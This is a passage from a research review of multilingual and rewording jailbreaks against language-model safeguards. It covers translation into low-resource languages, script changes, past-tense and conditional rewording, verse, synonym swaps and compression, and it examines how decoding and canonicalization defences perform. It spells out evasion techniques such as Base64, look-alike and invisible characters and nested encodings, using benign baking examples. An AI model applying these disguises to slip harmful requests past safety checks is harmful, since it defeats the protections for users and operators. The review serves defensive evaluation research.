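There may have been hardly any improvement since 2023. Two papers from 2026 suggest a dramatic one, but both use the wrong baseline. When Marx and Dunaiski sent single translated requests instead of conversations, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language (17% in Zulu and 13% in Swahili). They compare this with 83% for Swahili in 2023, but that figure came from ChatGPT with the role-play prompt added. Without that prompt, ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was 8%.

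*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 requests in English and their translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 across the 375 translations (9.3%). Gaikwad compares this rate with the 79% from 2023, but that was the combined result of four languages on a different model.

The largest recent study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), gives a better comparison because it reused the MultiJail prompts. The researchers collected 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. Most configurations differed only in how randomly the model chose its words.

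The later GPT configurations gave unsafe answers 4.2% to 6.6% of the time across the ten languages, compared with an average of about 5.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4 had given invalid replies to 13% of the Javanese prompts, while GPT-4.1 mini showed signs of not understanding in 0.3% of its Javanese replies and none of its replies in the other languages. Comprehension therefore seems to have improved much faster than safety in this model family, although the two studies scored replies differently and some of the later models were small, cheap ones.

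Newer models weren't reliably safer in the other families either. Among the Gemini configurations, the safest was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and the least safe was a version of Gemini 3 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku was also safer than Claude Haiku 4.5. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

English isn't always the safest language. For 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's, the rate of unsafe answers was higher in English than in low-resource languages. Grok averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the prompts, and found signs of this in only 2.2% of cases. With a second set of prompts, the rate was again higher in English for many configurations. The researchers have no explanation for this, but an attacker using Grok would on average have done better to write in English. GPT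 models, by contrast, often had their highest rates of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese.

To separate the effects of model, language and prompt, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a formula from exam marking, with models as the candidates and prompts as the questions. The chance that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

θ is the model's general safety, and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the further difficulty of that prompt in that language. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. With invented values of θ = 2, β = −1 and α = 1, the model is safe in English σ(3) = 95% of the time.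 If another language adds γ = 0.5 and τ = 1, with δ still zero, that falls to σ(1.5) = 82%.

After allowing for each language's overall effect, the researchers found that 44% of the prompts they compared were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the figure was between 17% and 27%. The worst prompts tended to involve physical crimes such as theft. The formula can locate a failure, but it has no term for comprehension, so it can't show whether the model understood the request.

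Models also varied more from one attempt to the next in the low-resource languages, which helps an attacker who can repeat a request.

The remaining gap is often modest in better-resourced languages. For *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), official bodies from eight countries and the European Union tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The share of acceptable replies stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English result in every language. Jailbreak prompts caused the most problems.

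Guards are also now reported to cover more languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) lists one guard with a reported coverage of 17 languages and another with 119, and notes that such guards rely heavily on machine translations of English safety data. *CREST* (2025) trains a guard in 13 well-resourced languages and uses similarities between languages to cover 100.

A guard, like a model, can understand a language without having learned to tell safe content from unsafe content in it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) warns that a guard with strong English scores may do badly in another language for this reason. Translated tests can miss such failures. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), prompts adapted to local circumstances exposed weaknesses in open models that direct translations had not.

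### Mixed languages and changed scripts

People often mix languages in one sentence, as in "How long should I bake a Roggenbrot in a hot oven?" They also write a language in another alphabet, as in "Skolko vremeni pech rzhanoy khleb v goryachey dukhovke?", a similar question in Russian written in Latin letters. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, lists both as known weak points. It adds that nobody yet knows whether failures outside English come mainly from the models or from the classifiers around them.

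Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested mixing languages and changing the script on three small open models, using 385 harmful requests and 18 languages. In one condition they translated only part of each request and left the rest in English. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 82% of these mixed requests when the other language was Yoruba and 85% when it was Zulu. Changing the script had a larger effect in some languages. The same model failed to refuse 15% of the requests in Hindi written in its usual Devanagari script and 99% of those in Hindi written in Latin letters.

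Ifebi and colleagues counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, so it's unclear how many of these replies would have helped an attacker. They also found that a change of script weakened the model's internal signs of harmful content. They take this as the reason it didn't refuse, but the change may also have made the request harder for the model to understand.

When Yoruba was converted to Latin letters, the measured success rate on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 fell from 75% to zero, which is hard to explain in terms of either comprehension or safety. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should remove little more than accents and other marks. The drop may come from a problem in the conversion or the scoring.

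The internal measurements help place some languages among the four combinations. For languages such as Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian, a simple detector could usually tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal activity, even in conditions where the model often failed to refuse. This is consistent with good comprehension but poor safety coverage. For Yoruba and Zulu, the detector did little better than chance in the later layers, so poor comprehension is more likely.

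*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal that English prompts did. The paper argues that models understand these prompts but don't connect them to refusal. Its evidence for understanding is that literal translations and localised versions have similar internal representations. Testing whether the model can state what a prompt asks for would be stronger evidence, since a model that barely understands either version might also represent them similarly.

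### Errors from translation and judging

Two of the 2026 studies tested Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba and got very different results. The model refused none of Ifebi and colleagues' requests, but gave unsafe answers to only 7 of Gaikwad's 75. The studies used different collections of requests, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The scoring probably matters more. Ifebi and colleagues discarded incoherent replies, but they checked only features such as length, valid characters and language. Nearly every reply passed, and fluent nonsense would have passed too. Gaikwad used a small version of Llama Guard to judge the Yoruba replies directly. Llama Guard may have missed harmful answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked its verdicts. Gaikwad also found that the model couldn't write fluent Yoruba song lyrics, so many of the replies that Ifebi and colleagues counted as successes were probably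 of little use.

Some of the prompts contain errors. Deng and colleagues had used native speakers and a second group of checkers, but when Zhang and colleagues had 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts rated again, 11% had noticeable problems. For example, a phrase about starting a car without its key had become "warm a car". Such mistakes were unusually common among the prompts on which models seemed least safe. If a model explains how to warm a car, its answer is harmless, but a judge that has the English original may record a failure. Across all the prompts, translation quality explained only about 1% of the prompt-specific differences between languages, so these errors distort individual results far more than averages.

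Even among the 315 English originals, Zhang and colleagues' automated rater classified 45 as benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details.

Automated judges make errors at rates that differ by language. In the joint test, the judge model disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on less than 5% in four of the ten languages. Its most common error was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. Errors of that size could hide a gap of 10% to 15% or create a false one, so Vij and colleagues based their safety results on the human verdicts. Zhang and colleagues' judge did better, agreeing with human reviewers on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300 replies, although the reviewers relied on Google Translate for several languages.

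Translating answers back into English before judging them causes a different problem. Translation software tends to produce fluent sentences, so it can make a broken Zulu answer look coherent. It can also lose important details. But an attacker who doesn't read Zulu would have to use the translation, so for that attacker it is the right text to judge. Yong and colleagues noticed that the back-translated answers were less detailed than GPT-4's answers to an English role-play prompt. They attributed this to GPT-4 writing better in English, but Google Translate may have removed some of the detail.

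## Experiments with rewording and shortening

A translator tries to preserve everything in a request, but someone who rewords or shortens a request to get it past a safeguard has a reason to leave out words that reveal its purpose. Those words often also say what the request asks for. The resulting text is readable and needs no decoding, so the attacker's main risk is *meaning drift*, in which the text comes to ask for something else.

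An example problem reads, "A bakery fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. It gives a quarter of the rolls to a school and sells the rest at 50p each. How much money does it take?" There are 72 rolls, the school gets 18, and the other 54 sell for £27. If someone rewords the problem as "A bakery bakes half a dozen trays of a dozen rolls and sells them at 50p apiece. What are its takings?", the rolls given to the school are left out. A model will then answer £36, which is correct for the reworded question.

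A better model would also answer £36, because the new text doesn't mention a school. The three-factor formula counts this as a failure to recover the original meaning, even though the model interpreted every word of the new text correctly.

### Rewriting by machine

In much of this research, a second language model repeatedly rewords the request, guided by whether the target model answered and whether the request is still on topic. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) sorts failed attempts in a similar way, into those that still reveal enough harmful intent to trigger a refusal, those that have drifted from the original aim, and those that give the target too little context for a substantial answer. *SEMA* (2026) trains its rewriting model with a reward that takes drift into account, as scored by another language model.

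The two signals conflict because the easiest way for a rewriter to get an answer is to turn a forbidden question into a permitted one. Suppose a rewriter produces 1,000 versions, of which 900 keep the meaning and 100 have drifted into something harmless. If the target answers 5% of the faithful versions and 95% of the drifted ones, it answers 45 faithful versions and 95 drifted ones. Drifted versions are 10% of the attempts but 68% of the apparent successes. If better refusal training cuts the 5% to 1%, their share of the apparent successes rises to 91%.

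So the safer the target model is, the more a success rate depends on how well someone checks whether the rewording preserved the meaning. Checking only the topic is a weak test, since both versions of the bakery problem are about selling rolls. Unnoticed changes in meaning may partly explain why PAIR's rewording reduced accuracy on maths problems so much.

### A change of tense

Some changes of form seem too small to cause drift. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, much as "Write instructions for baking a rye loaf" might become "How did people bake rye loaves?" They made up to 20 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt drew a harmful answer. GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and a simple set of rules scored the answers separately.

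| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |

The measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of judge, and changing the judge halves it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repeated attempts also raise it. On GPT-4o, a single attempt worked 57% of the time, compared with 88% for up to 20 attempts. Twelve requests failed on every attempt, so success depended partly on the request itself.

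The attack did worse on topics with conspicuous vocabulary, such as harassment, and on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem that glorifies a particular event. It did best where general knowledge was enough. Drift would explain part of this, because a question about how people used to do something can't easily ask for one particular piece of writing. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried the attack on OpenAI's o1 models, some of the "successful" replies explained in general how to write an article without providing the article.

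OpenAI's input filters for the o1 models also blocked, on average, 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. The past-tense requests were still in plain language, so the filters must have been able to process them, whereas a small guard model might be unable to decode a cipher. The filters may have learned the usual phrasing of harmful requests too narrowly, or they may have classified questions about history as less dangerous, which is sometimes correct.

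Fine-tuning could remove the weakness, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 of the requests and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, attack success fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 2% of the data, attack success was 24% and the model refused 6% of the borderline requests.

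The requests in that dataset are commands, so the rewording both turned them into questions and moved them from the present to the past tense. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) separated these two changes by putting the same 100 requests into eight grammatical forms. It tested 16 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, with ten attempts per request and an automated judge that agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample. Attacks on every model succeeded most often with the conditional form, as in "If I wanted to bake a rye loaf, how would I do it?", which raised the success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over the command.

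Klerings and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. In three open datasets that developers use to train models after their initial training, commands made up 59% to 87% of all commands and questions at every stage. So the researchers trained an untuned Llama 3.1 8B, once with safety examples written only as commands and once with the same examples in varied forms.

| Form of the harmful request | Attack success, safety examples all commands | Attack success, safety examples in varied forms |
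|---|---|---|
| Command | 0% | 23% |
| Present-tense question | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 40% | 11% |
| Conditional | 85% | 8% |

In this model, at least, most of the past-tense effect comes from phrasing the request as a question. The past tense itself adds 20 points, and the future tense only 2. This is also stronger evidence for unfamiliarity than the cipher results, because an English question can hardly overload a model and the researchers changed the training data directly. The fix had a drawback here too, since the model trained on varied forms answered more of the plain commands. Klerings and colleagues attribute this partly to the model having seen fewer refusals of commands.

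They checked samples of the reworded requests for correct grammar, which is a looser test than checking whether each one still asked for the same thing. They also found that a detector trained on a model's internal activity identified harmful requests about equally well in every form. But it was right only around 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the models' recognition of harm may have been stable but not strong.

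Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, repeated the tense test on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 60 prompts about crimes and deceptions relevant to West Africa, in English and Hausa. Across both languages, the models gave unsafe answers to 60.0% of the present-tense prompts, 84.4% of the past-tense ones and 42.8% of the future-tense ones. In English alone, GPT-5.1's rate of unsafe answers rose from 38% in the present tense to 83% in the past. Two experts checked 270 of the automated judge's verdicts and agreed with 87%.

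The future tense helped the attacker in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2024 experiments but hurt in Said and Sani's. The different baselines may explain this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared their rewordings with commands, whereas Said and Sani's present-tense prompts were already phrased as "how to" requests, so there was less to gain from a further change of form.

A 60% baseline also suggests that many of the prompts were ones that developers don't train models to refuse very firmly, such as a request for ways to cheat in a supervised exam. The past-tense version was about how students cheated five years ago. An answer would help someone cheat now only if the methods still work, so some of the increase probably comes from drift in what the prompt requests.

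There is less evidence for the models of 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried a single persuasive rewrite of each request, with no feedback from the target, and counted a success only if at least four of five judges agreed. It worked in 0.42% of attempts on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on the later Fable 5.1, so a newer version isn't always more resistant. Persuasion adds arguments to a request and doesn't necessarily disguise it, so we can't infer from these figures how the same models would handle a change of tense.

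### Requests in verse

Rewriting a request as a poem changes it much more than changing its tense does. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 harmful requests as poems in English and Italian and sent each one once to 25 models. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. The number of poems that got an unsafe answer ranged from none for GPT-5 nano to all 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

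Twenty poems by people who wanted them to work are weak evidence about verse in general, so the researchers had another model, DeepSeek-R1, turn all 1,200 prompts of a standard safety benchmark into verse, using the same instructions each time. Average attack success rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse, with large differences between developers.

| Developer | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
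| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Three open models judged the answers by majority vote. Human annotators labelled 600 of the answers as a check, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement.

I'd still be cautious about reading 43% as the rate of useful harmful answers. The researchers checked that each poem stayed in the same hazard category as the original request and discarded fewer than 1% of the poems, so a request about one particular fraud could have become a request about fraud in general and still passed. They also counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the reply contained no instructions. Their harmless sample poem asks for the method behind "a cake whose layers intertwine". That could be a marble cake or a braided one, and a good recipe for either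 would look like a success.

Smaller models from the same developer often resisted the poems better. On the 1,200 converted prompts, the attack success rates were 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for GPT-5, though size made almost no difference among Google's models. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may fail to work out what a poem is asking. This would match the results for ciphers, but it can't be confirmed from their labels, because a reply that misunderstands the request counts as safe, just as a refusal does.

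In a follow-up, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which feature of verse gets one open model, Qwen3-14B, to give unsafe answers. Using 30 pairs, they removed features one at a time from poems that had succeeded and added them to prose that had failed. No single feature was decisive. Adding rhyme to the prose got unsafe answers to 7 of 30 requests that the model had refused, but in those cases the writer had to replace an alarming word with a milder one to make the rhyme. Putting the alarming words back into the poems also changed the outcome, while swapping more neutral words didn't.

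### The effect of single words

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested whether changing one word can change whether a model refuses, using eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They took harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused and replaced one word in each with a milder synonym, while a separate judge checked that the meaning stayed the same. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method had marked as unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points.

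Swapping in a synonym is the clearest case in which the trade-off almost disappears, because it makes a refusal less likely without making the request harder to understand. Zhang and colleagues report that such swaps also raised the answer rate on harmful prompts. A defender can't solve this just by rewording the request again, since a rewording that preserves the meaning also preserves the harm. One such defence in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) left attack success 2.67 points higher than no defence.

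In 57 of the harmless prompts, the trigger was a phrase such as "what steps", which Zhang and colleagues deleted. Refusals fell by 4 to 50 points, but the researchers point out that the larger drop came with a change in the request, because the deleted phrase had been part of what the user asked for.

### What shortening removes

Shortening works because language is redundant, meaning that readers can predict much of a text from the rest of it. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated that printed English carries roughly 1 bit of information per character. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits. The redundancy is then

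1 − 1/4.75 ≈ 79%

Shortening "How long should I bake a rye loaf in a hot oven?" to "how long bake rye loaf hot oven" removes five of its twelve words without changing its meaning. A classifier that looks for questions about baking can still detect it, because "bake", "loaf" and "oven" remain. Cutting it further to "rye, hot oven, mins?" removes "bake" and "loaf", which makes the request harder to detect, but the model also needed "loaf" to know what was being baked. The first cuts therefore hide almost nothing, while the later ones hide the request from both the classifier and the model. An attacker gains only by cutting words that matter more to the classifier than to the model.

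Shortening a prompt sometimes exposes the request in it. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to reduce a prompt to the words that express what the user wants, then gave the result to the target model alongside the original prompt. Average attack success on three older models fell from 35% to 1%. The jailbreaks in that test had disguised the request with stories, arguments or strings of odd characters, redundant text that the small model could remove.

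Most research on shortening prompts aims to save money rather than to obfuscate them. Companies pay for every token a model reads, so *prompt compression* software scores the tokens in a long prompt and deletes the least important. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods on three inexpensive models and found that all of them appeared to increase the number of invented facts in the answers, mainly because information had been lost. Some methods performed better than others at high compression ratios.

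The right amount to cut varies from text to text. *LLMLingua-2* (2024) normally shortens every text by the same factor. Adjusting the factor for each text while keeping the overall reduction the same improved performance by 4.5% at five-fold compression and 4.4% at seven-fold. A one-sentence request has very little padding compared with a long text, so an attacker couldn't expect the model to still understand it after the same amount of compression.

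In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, Nguyen and Lin (2026) tested harmful requests using an encoder that compressed each whole request into a short series of vectors rather than shorter text. The model answered from those vectors alone. On 156 harmful prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 37%, and that of one version of Mistral 7B fell from 63% to 11%. Llama 2 7B's rate fell much less, from 97% to 86%.

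The encoders had learned to preserve content, but their training didn't reward preserving whatever triggers a refusal. For two of the models, Nguyen and Lin also found that the internal signal behind refusals collapsed after compression. This supports the idea that a request's content can be separated from its refusal cues. Users can't type vectors into a chat window, however, so the risk arises only where a company compresses their requests itself.

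| Study | Material | Several lengths | Accuracy of answers | Refusals or attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMLingua-2* | Long harmless texts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nguyen and Lin | Harmful requests as vectors | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmless requests minus one phrase | No | No | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Jailbreak prompts, shortened by the defender | No | On harmless tasks | Yes |

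None of these studies shortened harmful requests in steps and measured how many got past a classifier, how many the model understood and how accurate its answers were. The claim that abbreviation hides a request only by damaging it is therefore a reasonable inference from how language works.

### How to tell whether the meaning survived

Every result in this section depends on some measure of whether the new text still asks for the same thing. The cheapest is *embedding similarity*. A model turns each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way:

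similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A similarity score can overstate or understate how much a rewording changes a task. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) reworded programming tasks step by step and had a model explain its solutions. The explanations often differed greatly from the first one, but more than half of those at a distance of 0.30 or more came with code that still passed the original tests. The two bakery problems, by contrast, share a setting, a product and a price, so they would probably score as similar despite having different answers.

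*Entailment* is a stricter test, in which a model checks whether each text follows logically from the other. The reworded bakery problem should fail, since nothing in it implies that a school got any rolls. *D-Judge* (2026) compared two-way entailment with a similarity cut-off of 0.8 on 100 rewritten answers that people had also judged. Entailment matched the human verdicts better, and people agreed with it on 90% of the rewrites it accepted.

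One in ten accepted rewrites therefore has altered content, and a search that keeps every rewrite the target answers will tend to accumulate these. Entailment also works better for statements than for questions. It depends on literal meaning, so a poem about a guarded oven doesn't entail a request for a cake recipe, even if every reader understands it as one.

A language model can instead judge whether two prompts have the same intent, but the result depends on the judge's instructions. *LatentBreak* (2025) tells its judge to ignore minor details if the core intent is unchanged, and needs a separate rule to catch an added "not". Such a judge might well treat the school's share of the rolls as a minor detail.

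People are better at judging whether a rewording preserves the original request, though they are slow and can also be misled. Someone who has just read the original tends to fill in whatever the rewording leaves out. A fairer test would have a person who has never seen the original read the new text and write down the request as they understand it. For a technical request, that person would have to be an expert, because a layperson may not know that an omitted temperature matters.

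A correct answer is the strictest evidence that the model understood the request, and the jailbreak tax relies on it. If the model answers £27, it probably understood the detail about the school's quarter. But a problem about 12 trays of 6 rolls also gives £27, and a wrong answer may come from an arithmetic error. More importantly, most requests that safeguards are meant to stop have no answer key, unlike maths problems and exam questions.

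## Tests of defences that restore the plain text

A cipher hides a request only while the safety classifier can't read it. If a program first decodes the request into plain English, even a small classifier can judge it. This is an example of *canonicalization*, which means converting an input to one standard plain form before checking it. Canonicalization lets a weak classifier read some of the disguised requests that the model it protects can read, but only if the defender thought to include those disguises.

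### What two guards blocked without decoding

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 19 disguises without decoding the prompts first. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and each disguised prompt named its encoding. The table shows how many harmful requests each guard blocked.

| Disguise | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
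|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 92 | 75 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 |
| Extra accents and marks | 79 | 25 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 73 |
| Twelve ciphers and computer encodings | 0 to 2 | 0 |

Both guards did fairly well when the words stayed nearly intact, except that WildGuard failed on full-width letters and extra marks. Full-width letters are wide versions of the Latin alphabet used alongside Chinese and Japanese characters. Standard software converts them to ordinary letters in one step, and WildGuard would then presumably block about 99 of the 100 requests instead of none.

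However, decoding can't make a guard more accurate than it is on plain text. Even in plain text, Llama Guard blocked 23 of the harmless requests and WildGuard blocked 45. Those requests are deliberately close to harmful subjects, so the guards would wrongly block far fewer requests from ordinary users.

A guard can miss a disguised request because it fails to decode the text, or because it decodes the text and still allows the request. To distinguish these causes, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple detector to recognise harm from each guard's internal activity on plain requests, then applied it to the disguised ones. With invisible characters between the letters, the detector recognised harm in about 8 of the 100 harmful requests that Llama Guard nevertheless allowed, and in about 7 for WildGuard. The detector gave no reliable result for the ciphers. More safety training might fix the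 cases where the guard detects harm but still allows the request. Removing the invisible characters should help in both cases, because the guard then receives the plain text.

### One question, five repairs

Suppose someone has disguised the question about the rye loaf in five ways at once. The first two words are in full-width letters, the "a" in "bake" is a Cyrillic letter that looks the same, an invisible character sits inside "should", "rye loaf" is in Base64, and the ending is in German.

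| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Input | Ｈｏｗ ｌｏｎｇ should I bаke a cnllIGxvYWY= in einem heißen Ofen? |
| Standardise Unicode, the common code for the world's characters | How long should I bаke a cnllIGxvYWY= in einem heißen Ofen? |
| Map look-alike characters | No visible change, but a search for "bake" now finds it |
| Remove invisible characters | No visible change, but "should" now has six characters instead of seven |
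| Decode known encodings | How long should I bake a rye loaf in einem heißen Ofen? |
| Translate | How long should I bake a rye loaf in a hot oven? |

The classifier should then check every version, because each repair can damage text that did not need it. If the software replaces Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes, the Russian word for juice, "сок", becomes a meaningless "cok" that a translator could no longer recognise. Some systems also replace digits that can stand for letters, such as 4 for "a" and 3 for "e", which would change "bake for 43 minutes" into "bake for ae minutes". Converting everything to lower case ruins Base64, where capital and small letters have different values.

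Finding the encoded part of a prompt is harder than decoding it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) looks for Base64 by sliding a four-character window along the prompt and checking whether all four characters belong to the Base64 alphabet. "Long", "bake", "loaf" and "oven" all pass that test. *Reflex-Guard* acknowledges that harmless prompts can contain such patterns, so a match alone isn't enough to justify blocking one. A decoder can also try the conversion and keep the result only if it is readable, which would rule out "bake" because it decodes to the letter "m" and two unreadable bytes.

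*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes an input scanner for AI agents that make payments. Without a decoder, the scanner caught look-alike, invisible and full-width characters but missed Base64 and the percent codes used in web addresses. One encoding may also contain another. For these nested encodings, the paper suggests running the decoders repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning it after each pass, but it didn't test this.

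That stopping rule fails for a letter shift such as ROT13, because applying it repeatedly switches between two versions forever. A system therefore needs a fixed limit on depth, and the number of versions grows quickly as that limit rises. Seven decoders applied up to three layers deep can produce 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 versions of one input. The defender must also decide whether to block or allow a text that is still encoded at the limit.

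### Block rates before and after decoding

*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a decoding layer in front of Llama Guard 3. The layer first tries to decode the text as Base64. If that fails, a language detector checks for Zulu, and Google Translate turns any Zulu into English. Otherwise, the layer tries every possible letter shift and looks for a result that the detector identifies as English.

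The researchers disguised 1,879 harmful requests in these three ways and applied seven other jailbreak methods, such as role-play. They also fine-tuned the guard on 940 examples of the same ten methods.

| Disguise | Blocked by Llama Guard alone | Blocked with decoding and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Letter shift | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Even perfect decoding can't fully explain why the Base64 figure rose to nearly 99%, because Llama Guard blocked only 81.64% of the same requests in plain English.

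Yang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately. Adding only the decoding layer raised the average block rate over all ten methods from 57.65% to 76.23%. If the whole gain came from the three disguises that the layer can undo, the average block rate for those three rose by about 62 points, from 13% to 75%. That is close to the guard's performance on plain English, the most a decoder could be expected to achieve.

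Fine-tuning without decoding gave an average block rate of 92.31%. Even if the tuned guard caught every prompt from the other seven methods, it must have blocked at least 74% of the encoded and Zulu ones. It could hardly have learned Zulu from the fewer than 300 training examples that used those three disguises. More likely, it learned to block anything that looked like Zulu or Base64, which training only on harmful examples would encourage.

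The test couldn't detect this problem, because the 2,000 harmless prompts were all ordinary text. The tuned guard might refuse a Zulu speaker's request for a bread recipe, whereas a guard that only translated the request would have a fair chance of allowing it.

Decoding added a median of 37.7 milliseconds to the 333 that the guard needed, nearly all of it for the letter shifts. The median for Zulu was only half a millisecond because most of the prompts weren't in Zulu and never went to the translator. A service whose users write in many languages would have to translate far more often. *X-Guard* (2025) routinely sends text through a language detector and a translator before the guard. The guard then receives the translation instead of the user's own words, so a translation error can become a safety error.

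### The audit of a layered defence

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. CASCADE looks for *prompt injection*, in which someone places instructions in text the model will read to make it do something its user or operator didn't intend. The results therefore don't directly measure how well CASCADE would stop a user's own forbidden request, but its rule engine is an unusually well-documented example of canonicalization.

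The engine standardises Unicode and replaces look-alike characters and digits used as letters with the letters they stand for. Its seven decoders cover Base64, ROT13, percent codes, octal and hexadecimal numbers, and two ways of writing characters as codes in web pages and programs. It then checks 93 patterns against four versions of the text: the original, the normalised text, one with repeated letters removed, and one in lower case. The whole process usually takes less than a millisecond.

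CASCADE also has a fuller pipeline, which compares the input's meaning with known examples and can refer doubtful cases to a person. The audit tested both pipelines on 3,479 malicious and 1,521 harmless texts.

| System and way of counting | Malicious texts caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | 61.05% | 6.05% |
| Rule engine, separate texts only | 43.48% | 6.01% |
| Pipeline, counting referrals | 94.77% | 11.70% |
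| Pipeline, counting referrals, separate texts only | 85.84% | 21.13% |
| Pipeline, counting only refusals | 0.80% | 1.51% |

The pipeline's 94.77% is less impressive given that it referred 68.5% of all the texts to a person. It refused only 51 of the 5,000 itself, and 23 of those were harmless.

The test collection also made detection too easy. About two thirds of the texts were other texts placed inside one of five fixed frames, and the malicious and harmless texts had different frames. A rule that checked only the frame would have caught 72.84% of the malicious texts with no false alarms, outperforming the rule engine. The rows for "separate texts only" leave out framed texts and duplicates, so they better indicate how the system would perform on new texts. Even those results overstate its performance, because the developers built and adjusted the system on the same collection.

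The audit never ran the rule engine without the decoders, so it doesn't show how much of the engine's 61% came from them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that the pipeline contained a different set of rules from the engine, so the difference between the two results doesn't show what the pipeline's extra stages added.

One of the malicious frames contained the word "ignore" in percent codes. The engine could decode these, yet it flagged only 449 of the 826 texts in that frame. This hints that decoding alone is not enough. "Ignore" is a common word, and a rule that flagged every use of it would stop many honest requests, so the classifier still has to determine what the word means in context.

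### False alarms from many checks

Each extra version gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Suppose ten checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless inputs, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless input gets through all ten with probability 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, so the share that at least one check flags is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%
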